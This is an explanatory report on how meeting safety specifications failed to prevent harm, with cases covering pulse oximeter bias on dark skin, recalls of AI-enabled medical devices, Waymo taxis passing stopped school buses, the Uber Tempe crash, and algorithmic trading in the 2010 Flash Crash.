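The problem became widely known in December 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Using hospital records that paired oximeter readings with arterial blood tests, they counted how often the blood test put saturation below 88 percent when the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent, a range that would reassure most doctors. This happened about 11.5 percent of the time for Black patients and 3.6 percent for white patients, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) that Roots Community Health Center, an Oakland clinic, filed in a lawsuit against companies that make or sell oximeters.

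A threefold difference is alarming, but it reflects more than the device's error. Among patients with reassuring readings, the share with dangerously low oxygen also depends on how common low oxygen is in their group, so a sicker group would have a higher share even if the oximeter were unbiased. Race is also only a rough guide to skin color, and in studies based on medical records, time can pass between the reading and the blood test. The FDA's literature review found an association between race and oximeter error or undetected low oxygen in 19 of 22 such studies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All 22 studies, however, relied on self-reported race.

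*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these difficulties. The researchers tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had supplied to Covid-19 patients at home, using 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. Staff took each oximeter reading immediately before drawing arterial blood, which gave 11,018 pairs of measurements. They measured skin tone with an optical instrument.

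For a given true saturation, the oximeters read on average 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on patients with dark skin than on those with light skin, depending on the model. Differences of this size had a large effect on the detection of low oxygen. The health service had told people at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94 or lower. When the true saturation was 92 or lower, the oximeters still read above 94 in 7.6 to 62.2 percent of cases for patients with dark skin and 1.2 to 26.9 percent for patients with light skin. Depending on the model, the rate for patients with dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate for patients with light skin.

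ARMS, however, showed no consistent pattern across skin tones. All five oximeters read too high when saturation was low and too low when it was high. Slightly higher readings for darker skin therefore increased the error in patients who were short of oxygen and often reduced it in patients who were not. These two effects largely canceled out when averaged over the whole range. A separate ARMS for the smaller group would have exposed the bias in the worked example, but it might not have for these devices, so requiring makers to report ARMS by skin tone would not be enough.

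False alarms became rarer as skin got darker, so Martin and colleagues reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. But a missed case can leave someone at home who should be in hospital, whereas a false alarm may lead to unnecessary oxygen and other treatment. The exact rates may not apply to people at home, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the bias worse.

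A second gap in the test is that volunteers differ from patients. The American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025) describes a 2025 study of 631 intensive-care patients at a San Francisco hospital, in which accuracy also varied with skin pigment. A medical news report on the same study, MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*, gives the overall ARMS as 3.9, well above the FDA's limit of 3. The average reading was too low for every racial group, by 2.4 points for white patients and 1.5 for Black patients, but falsely high readings were more common in patients with dark skin. Under the 2013 guidance, testers could warm volunteers' hands to improve circulation and cover the sensor to keep out stray light. These precautions make results easier to compare, but a pass then relies on the unstated assumption that patients will have warm hands and good circulation.

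### Thirty-four oximeters, four sets of criteria

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) measured how much the choice of test matters. The researchers tested 34 common oximeters on groups of at least 24 healthy adults, at least a quarter of whom had dark skin. They applied the two existing limits and the two sets of criteria that they expected ISO and the FDA to adopt. For groups of 24, the results were:

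| Criteria | Oximeters that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO standard, 2017 (ARMS of 4 percent or less) | 28 |
| FDA guidance, 2013 (ARMS of 3 percent or less) | 22 |
| Anticipated ISO criteria (ARMS and difference in bias by skin tone) | 21 |
| Anticipated FDA criteria | 1 |

The small size of the groups explains part of the last result. In 2024 the FDA proposed that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for ARMS, not just the estimate, should be below 3. Small groups produce wide intervals. The FDA calculated that a device tested on 24 people would need a true ARMS of about 2.1 or less to have an 80 percent chance of passing. More oximeters passed when the researchers used larger groups.

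The FDA also proposed that the average bias should differ between skin tones by less than 1.5 points for saturations above 85 percent, and by less than 3.5 points for saturations between 70 and 85 percent. The oximeter in the worked example, with its 3-point difference, would fail the first limit and pass the second.

Eighteen of the 34 oximeters could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers included. A pass for one of these devices therefore depends partly on who volunteered. This effect would be larger with the 10 participants the 2013 guidance called for.

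Only 11 of the 34 oximeters showed a more positive bias in people with dark skin. This contradicts the common claim that all pulse oximeters have this fault, and suggests that engineers can avoid it with existing technology. The result is harder to reconcile with the English study, in which all five oximeters read higher on darker skin, and the earlier laboratory test, in which nine of 11 performed worse on the darkest group. However, the studies used different devices and measures of performance, and the health of the participants also differed in the English study. Researchers can also easily miss a small bias when perhaps six people in a group of 24 have dark skin, so the other 23 devices may also have it.

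Six of the 34 oximeters failed to meet ISO's accuracy limit, and 12 failed to meet the FDA's stricter one. Where the limit applied, an investigator should record these oximeters as noncompliant, and the remedy is to enforce the limit. The specification gap concerns the oximeters that passed.

### The FDA's draft and the Oakland lawsuit

The FDA warned doctors and patients about inaccurate readings in February 2021, two months after the *New England Journal of Medicine* study. It held advisory panels in 2022 and 2024 and published a discussion paper between them. In January 2025 it issued a draft revision, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025).

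The draft raises the recommended number of participants from 10 to at least 150. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that each of three skin-tone groups should include at least a quarter of the participants. Makers would assess skin tone both by eye, on a ten-shade scale, and with an instrument. The draft keeps a limit on ARMS and adds limits on how much bias may vary with skin tone. It does not apply to oximeters sold for general wellness, which include many of those in pharmacies and online shops, though buyers may well use them for medical decisions.

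RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that two device industry groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, objected that the draft departs from the ISO standard, which ISO is revising. AdvaMed also argued that the FDA had increased clinical testing without enough justification. The complaint about diverging standards has some merit, because 21 oximeters met one set of anticipated criteria and only one met the other set.

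Martin and colleagues have the opposite worry, because the draft would still accept a difference of 1.5 points between people with very light and very dark skin at the saturations they studied. That is about the largest difference they found in the English oximeters, and it came with many more missed cases. The evidence favors them. A limit on average bias is better than a pooled ARMS, but a doctor can't tell from either how often the device will miss a patient who needs oxygen. In 2024, the FDA's staff proposed analyzing that directly, at a true saturation of 90 percent.

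The FDA has still not finished the revision. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency had made final guidance on oximeters a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, to be published if resources permit. The 2013 guidance remains in place nearly six years after the study that prompted its revision. Even final guidance would not be binding, and a maker could choose another method that satisfies the law.

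Some makers have acted ahead of the agency. In July 2026 Philips announced clearance of a new sensor with an ARMS of 1.6 percent, and said its accuracy differed by less than 0.5 percent between people with light and dark skin. A month earlier, according to MedTech Dive, Medtronic announced clearance of an updated system that it said exceeded the draft's requirements. These new products don't help patients whose hospitals keep using older sensors.

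In November 2023, Roots Community Health Center in Oakland, where most patients are Black, filed a lawsuit in California against Medtronic and 12 other companies, including the makers Masimo and GE HealthCare and the pharmacy chains CVS and Walgreens. Some of the companies' oximeters had FDA clearance and others did not. Roots wanted the companies to fix the devices or state plainly that they could be inaccurate on darker skin.

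Roots Community Health Center anticipated the defense that the FDA had cleared many of these oximeters. It argued that the agency recommended but did not require including darkly pigmented participants, that makers judged skin color subjectively, and that an oximeter could pass because it read accurately on a larger number of light-skinned people. It also argued that even a good laboratory study would not establish accuracy in sick patients with poor circulation. Later research supports most of these claims, but not any suggestion that every oximeter is biased.

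Medtronic settled in late 2024. According to MedTech Dive, it agreed to give its hospital customers in California labels and brochures about possible errors on darker skin, but the parties didn't disclose the full terms. Three distributors, Veridian, Gurin and Zewa, also settled, while Roots Community Health said it was continuing the case against several other defendants. Because Medtronic settled, no court ruled on whether clearance protected it or whether federal law preempted (displaced) the state claims against it.

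Labels are a limited remedy because a nurse who reads one learns that a reading of 94 may be too high, but not by how much. The error depends on the device model, the patient's skin and the true saturation, which is what the nurse is trying to measure. Martin and colleagues concluded that they could not draw up a single clinical rule from their results because of this variation. They advised relying more on trends and other signs of illness than on any one reading.

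### AI-enabled devices and the limits of recall counts

Most medical devices that use AI also reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require makers to test them prospectively on patients. Two studies have examined whether makers recall untested devices more often.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database as of November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices, or 6.3 percent. Of the 182 events, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 came within a year of clearance. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the study found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95 percent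 confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that makers skip such testing because it isn't required.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 devices from authorization until a recall or the end of August 2024. Makers recalled 43 of them, or 4.8 percent, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true figure, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data fit anything from a slightly lower recall rate to one three and a half times as high. Ren and colleagues nevertheless concluded that missing information "was associated with a higher chance of recall", a firmer claim than the interval supports.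 They also estimated that devices people had used incorrectly had 3.33 times the recall rate, but with an interval of 0.97 to 10.71.

The two results are compatible, since their intervals overlap, and both suggest more recalls among devices without good clinical evidence. But the two sets of devices must also overlap heavily, so the second study is hardly an independent check on the first. The count of 182 events also overstates the evidence, because Lee, Kramer and colleagues counted a recall once for every device it covered. Recalls were more strongly associated with the type of company than with validation. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors press such companies to launch quickly, though larger companies may also have more users to notice a fault.

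Neither study shows how many of the recalled devices met their specifications. Chen, Teng and colleagues came closest in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025), which sorted 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices by root cause. Software design accounted for 42 percent, compared with 7 percent of recalls for all devices with 510(k) clearance, and the makers were still investigating another 23 percent. The software design category does not distinguish between code that departed from a sound requirement and code that correctly implemented a bad one, so the 42 percent cannot be read as the share caused by flawed specifications. The causes also come mainly from the makers' own investigations, which the FDA then reviews.

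A recent notice about a breathing machine that is not AI-enabled illustrates the difficulty. In FDA's *Medical Device Correction Update Luna® G3 BPAP System (Model LG3800-30VT)* (2026), published in November, React Health reported that a "data handling issue" could produce incorrect statistics about the air pressure patients had received. That description would fit either a coding mistake or a requirement that nobody had thought through. An investigator would need the design that the FDA cleared and the maker's internal requirements to tell which it was.

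Recall counts also leave out many corrections. Lee, Kramer and colleagues could not include software updates that makers had not labeled as recalls. Updates are the easiest way to correct an AI-enabled device. FDA regulations define a recall as the removal or correction of a product that the agency considers in violation of the law, so a device that performs as its maker promised but works poorly for some patients may never appear in the database.

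User complaints are not much better at revealing such a gap. Between January 2000 and October 2023, the FDA received 12,248 reports of problems with pulse oximeters. Its staff searched them for deaths and for the word "skin", and reviewed the 681 matching reports. They found 101 that might have involved an inaccurate reading, of which three mentioned skin pigmentation. A nurse who sees a reading of 95% has no reason to report it unless a test of the patient's arterial blood shows that it is wrong.

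## Driving systems: dangerous behavior that no safety standard ruled out

The accuracy limits for pulse oximeters applied to an average, so devices could meet them and still be inaccurate for some patients. The first UN regulation on automated driving states its limits more explicitly, with a formula that separates the collisions a car must avoid from those it need not. US federal standards contain almost nothing about how a car should drive, so a fleet of driverless taxis could pass stopped school buses without breaching any of those standards.

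### A formula for collisions

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without the driver's help. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, but the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h. Before an authority approves a vehicle type, the maker submits a sample vehicle to a technical service, which audits the maker's safety analysis and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads.

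The formula applies when a slower car cuts in just ahead. The system must avoid hitting it if the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the cars divided by the difference in their speeds, satisfies

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed. The clock starts when the other car's front tire is 30 cm past the lane marking. If the automated car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster, the threshold is

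10 / 12 + 0.35 ≈ 1.18 seconds

or about 1.2 seconds, the same as in the original version. At that difference in speed, 1.18 seconds corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The system must avoid the collision if the other car cuts in 12 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 11 metres ahead.

The formula describes a car that takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at a steady 6 m/s². It closes on the other car by 0.35v before braking and by v²/(2 × 6) during braking, and the threshold is the sum of these distances divided by v. A car that braked this way would hit the other at a relative speed of about 11 km/h if the gap were 11 metres, and about 30 km/h if it were 6 metres.

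The requirement also assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If its driver cuts in and then brakes for a queue, the formula no longer applies. The pedestrian rule requires the system, at speeds up to 60 km/h, to avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at walking pace (5 km/h or less), but it doesn't cover someone running from a broken-down car.

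The regulation also restricts other collisions. A general clause forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and another sentence requires it to avoid any collision that it safely can. The drafters accepted that a system may not fully achieve this outside the listed conditions, but even there it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it controls the car. The formula is likely to carry more weight in an approval than the general clause, because an examiner can check it on a test track, while people can disagree about which collisions were preventable.

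Any gap here is in the acceptance measure, and the drafters left it knowingly. They had to set some threshold, because no car can stop instantly, but they could have set a stricter one. Many modern cars can brake at about 9 m/s² on a dry road, and using that figure would reduce the threshold from 1.18 seconds to 0.91 and the distance from 11.8 metres to 9.1. The formula also ignores swerving. But few cars could meet the stricter threshold on a wet road, and a system that brakes harder may cause more rear-end collisions.

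### What the newer UN rules change

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are a new regulation, No. 185, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries that certify vehicles differently, including the United States.

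The drafters moved away from formulas. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that under the parallel rules the case must cover the entire driving task, and the maker must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

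A safety case can cover hazards that no standard test includes, such as a stopped school bus. But like the work that ISO 21448 requires, it covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and examiners have no agreed numerical threshold for failing it. Monitoring driving systems in service is therefore probably the most valuable of the changes, because it can reveal behavior that neither the maker nor the examiner expected.

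The rules are also hard to put into words. An expert from Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user", and some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to explore the proposal further. The draft already listed animal behaviors in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

### What the American label covers

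American car makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, using a permanent label that is usually on the driver's door frame. Some of the standards cover equipment that helps drivers avoid crashes, such as brakes, lights and tires. Others cover how well the vehicle protects people in a crash, or hazards afterwards, such as leaking fuel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must write the standards in objective terms, so that a maker and the agency get the same result from the same test. This is easier to do for stopping distance than for good judgment at an intersection. In 2024 NHTSA came closer to regulating driving behavior with a standard for automatic emergency braking, but it gave most makers until September 2029 to comply.

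The federal government regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers and write most traffic laws. This division worked as long as every vehicle had a human driver. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and police can cite those who don't. But no federal standard makes obeying that law a condition of selling or operating an automated driving system. The United Nations regulation does require a system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it operates. That regulation would not cover an ordinary city street, but if a US standard had included the same clause, illegally passing a school bus would have violated the standard.

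Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its fifth-generation system drives Jaguar I-Pace cars, which have ordinary steering wheels and pedals. The certification label on each car covers its brakes and airbags, but not how Waymo's software drives it.

The law partly makes up for gaps in the safety standards by separately requiring manufacturers to recall any vehicle or equipment that has a safety-related defect, even if it meets every standard. A manufacturer that meets the standards can also still be held liable for damages. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system.

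### Why the taxis drove past school buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on and off. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside such a bus, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and away along the other side. Nobody was in the car to intervene. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

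Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA in December 2025, explains the fault. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With this method, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature then moved the car forward while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

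The feature existed before August, but Waymo reported that the behavior appeared only with the new release. The car was supposed to stay stopped for a school bus and to avoid obstructing priority vehicles. The software ranked these requirements wrongly, but this did no apparent harm until the new predictions brought them into conflict. Those predictions were also wrong, since a car waiting for a school bus is not usually in its way. The main fault was therefore the ranking, although a false assumption triggered the behavior. Like Boeing's extension of MCAS, the update shows that changing one part of a system can invalidate an earlier safety analysis of another.

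The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, from between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. On the recall form, Waymo left blank the spaces for the number of any federal safety standard violated, which is consistent with a recall for a defect rather than for noncompliance. Of the four findings an investigator can make, this case matches the one where no requirement applied, because no federal requirement covered the function that failed, although the cars had broken state traffic law.

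| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributed to the fault | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent software change | 38 |
| 5 November | The first cars receive it | 44 |
| 17 November | All affected cars have it | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
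| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report | 79 |

At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 12.5 million miles in the 44 days before the first fix. Waymo's monitoring detected the 22 September event, but its engineers did not identify the cause until October, when they investigated a rise in such events. Every car already had the new software by the time Waymo decided on a recall, so the recall did not change the cars again. It did put the defect on the public record and give NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

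Someone could have written a better specification in advance. Under Texas law, a driver who has stopped for a school bus must wait until the bus moves off, its signals stop or its driver waves the car on. An engineer could have turned this into a rule that no other feature may override, and tested every new release against it. A few situations would have needed more thought, such as what to do when an ambulance comes up behind the car while children are crossing. But the basic requirement was already law, and drivers learn it before they get a license.

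### Violations after the fix

On 5 November, the day the first cars received the new software, Waymo wrote to assure the Austin school district (Austin ISD) that updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November, in a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that it had counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while students travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

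Waymo took 12 days to install the update across its fleet, so some of those five passings may have involved cars that did not yet have it. That delay cannot explain the later violations, which FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

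In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. If the remaining failures were rare, the test could easily have missed them. For example, if a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, then by the rule of three Waymo would need about 3,000 realistic trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure. A parking lot also lacks much of what confuses a car on a busy street.

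One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal accident investigator, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of a five-lane road. Its software sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus illegally during the same stop.

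The software had stopped the car correctly, but a remote agent's mistake then set it moving. The gap seems to be a false assumption that agents would reliably notice what the car's cameras showed, though nobody has yet explained why this agent answered wrongly. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. A specification for the software alone would not cover this kind of failure, because remote staff are part of the system that decides whether the car moves. Waymo could have anticipated that agents would make mistakes and required a second check before a car passed anything that might be a school bus. Deciding how many checks to require would have been harder without data on how often agents get such questions wrong.

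The dispute now includes how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year by all drivers. Waymo accounts for a tiny share of both those passings and the city's traffic, so the counts can't show whether its cars are safer than human drivers without data on how many stopped buses each group met.

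Assistant Chief Pickford of the district's police told FOX 7 that about 98 percent of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). This is slightly unfair, because he was comparing individual drivers with a whole fleet, and most individual Waymo cars may not have offended twice either. But the cars run the same software, so the fleet is in some ways one driver. Citing one car does not change how the others drive, and a fault stays in every car until the company corrects it.

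The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026. It later added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. The agency published preliminary facts on 3 March but has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order a recall.

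NHTSA can order a recall. On 6 November 2026 it opened a further inquiry into whether the December recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

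The November update may have corrected the fault it was written for, which made cars move off to clear the way for a bus. Other faults and human mistakes may have led cars past stopped buses in the later incidents. The danger to a child crossing the road is the same either way, and NHTSA has to decide whether a remedy is adequate if it removes one cause of a dangerous behavior and leaves the others. Waymo also issued recalls in 2026 over flooded roads and construction zones.

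### The pedestrian in Tempe

An earlier death involved a much cruder omission. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Volvo had certified the original car, an XC90, but Uber had added an experimental self-driving system that nobody had certified and that no federal standard required anyone to certify. The crash is therefore not an example of a certified system causing harm, but it is still useful because the NTSB, which finished its investigation in 2019, traced the failure to specific design assumptions.

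The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres away from her. Firm braking would have stopped it within about 30 metres. But Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it switched, it discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not determine that Herzberg was walking steadily into the car's path.

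The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard because false alarms had caused needless emergency stops. During that second, Uber relied on the human operator to take over, but the operator was looking at a phone. Uber also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

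The gap came from falsely assuming that pedestrians cross at crosswalks and that people will closely watch a machine that usually works. Uber could easily have corrected the first assumption in advance. About three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen away from intersections, and city drivers often see people cross outside crosswalks.

Certification under the American rules would not have helped, since no federal standard then tested whether a car could recognize a pedestrian. The UN regulation postdates the crash and would not have covered that road. The car was also traveling at about 70 km/h, and the regulation requires a system to avoid a crossing pedestrian only at speeds up to 60 km/h. But the regulation's pedestrian test would probably have exposed the fault at a lower speed, because it was written for roads without crosswalks.

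## Automated trading: algorithms that followed their instructions in a falling market

Trading algorithms are harder to test than driving systems. A pedestrian on a test track behaves much like a pedestrian anywhere else, but much of what a trading algorithm reacts to comes from other firms' algorithms, which react to it in turn. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, US share indexes that had already fallen during the day dropped another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. As far as anyone has established, most of the programs involved followed their owners' instructions.

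### An order with no price limit

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote the official account. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary. Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm in New York, standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

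At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further falls. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume:

qₜ = 0.09 × Vₜ₋₁

Here qₜ is the number of contracts it sells in a given minute and Vₜ₋₁ is the number all traders exchanged in the previous minute. The instruction set no minimum price or minimum time. For an earlier order of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours that way, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

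The instruction relied on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. This is an assumption about the world, the K in K, S ⊢ R. It is usually reasonable, but it fails when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, who buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much, bought some of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. If this raised volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the algorithm would double its sales from 1,800 to 3,600 a minute, although no new buyer had arrived.

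The extra sales can themselves add to the volume. Let B be the contracts that others trade each minute for unrelated reasons, and suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale. Then V = B + kq, and sales settle at

q = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09k)

If B is 20,000 and nobody resells (k = 1), the algorithm sells about 1,980 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, it sells about 3,270, and at ten times it sells 18,000. Above about 11 times there is no steady rate, and sales keep growing until the order is complete. The real algorithm never reached such speeds, because resale was slower and other investors bought some of the contracts. But how fast it sold depended partly on how often others resold, which the company could not control or easily observe.

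Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter or cancel orders during the pause, and the price began to rise soon after it ended.

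### Shares that sold for a cent

Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheaper futures and selling the equivalent shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to trade shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move, so that staff could check whether the data were right. This was a sensible precaution for any one firm, but so many systems paused at about 2:45 that some shares had almost no buyers left.

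Market makers, firms with a duty to keep quoting both a buying and a selling price, could meet that duty with "stub quotes" so far from the market that nobody would normally accept them, such as an offer to buy at one cent. When the other buyers disappeared, automatic orders to sell at the best available price were filled at the stub quotes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) recounts that shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Stub quotes satisfied the wording of the quoting rule but defeated its purpose, and the SEC approved a ban on them in November 2010.

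Over 98 percent of the shares that traded between 2:40 and 3:00 did so within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. The exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price, but they let sales at half price stand. Traders told investigators they couldn't predict which trades would be canceled, which gave them another reason to stay out of the market.

### The dispute over causes

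In the official account, the large sale was the trigger in a market already short of buyers. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected on the day the report came out. It called the sale a legitimate hedge that made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume. During the steepest three and a half minutes, the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of all sales, and it sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising.

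The 5 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the algorithm worked from the previous minute's volume. In the minute when volume doubles to 40,000, it still sells 1,800 contracts, or 4.5 percent, and catches up a minute later. The rising market is stronger evidence. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and about 40,000 in the six minutes after it, so it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery. Its speed alone can't explain the fall, and how many others were willing to buy mattered at least as much.

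*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *Journal of Finance*, 2017) supports this with records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts over four days. It classifies 16 accounts as high-frequency traders based on their behavior on the three days before the crash. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and slower intermediaries held at most 1,500. But longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy, so the usual intermediaries could absorb only a small part of the difference.

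Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the link between the high-frequency traders' holdings and price movements hardly changed while prices were falling, though it did change for the slower intermediaries. This is good evidence that the fast traders didn't panic, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. They sold about 2,000 contracts into the falling market, and their usual practice of trading heavily while holding little helped produce the misleading volume. The study isn't an independent check on the official account, which drew partly on the study's first version.

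In April 2015, US authorities brought a very different case, accusing Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them to mislead other traders. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how Sarao's program kept five or six large sell orders in the market for more than two hours on the day of the crash, priced just high enough that nobody would accept them. The orders were worth about $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all visible sell orders. The program replaced or modified them more than 19,000 times.

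Sarao admitted manipulating the market that day and on at least 11 others. The court ordered him to give up $12.9 million in profits and pay a $25.7 million penalty. He had already spent four months in jail when he received a year of home detention in the criminal case in 2020, according to Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020).

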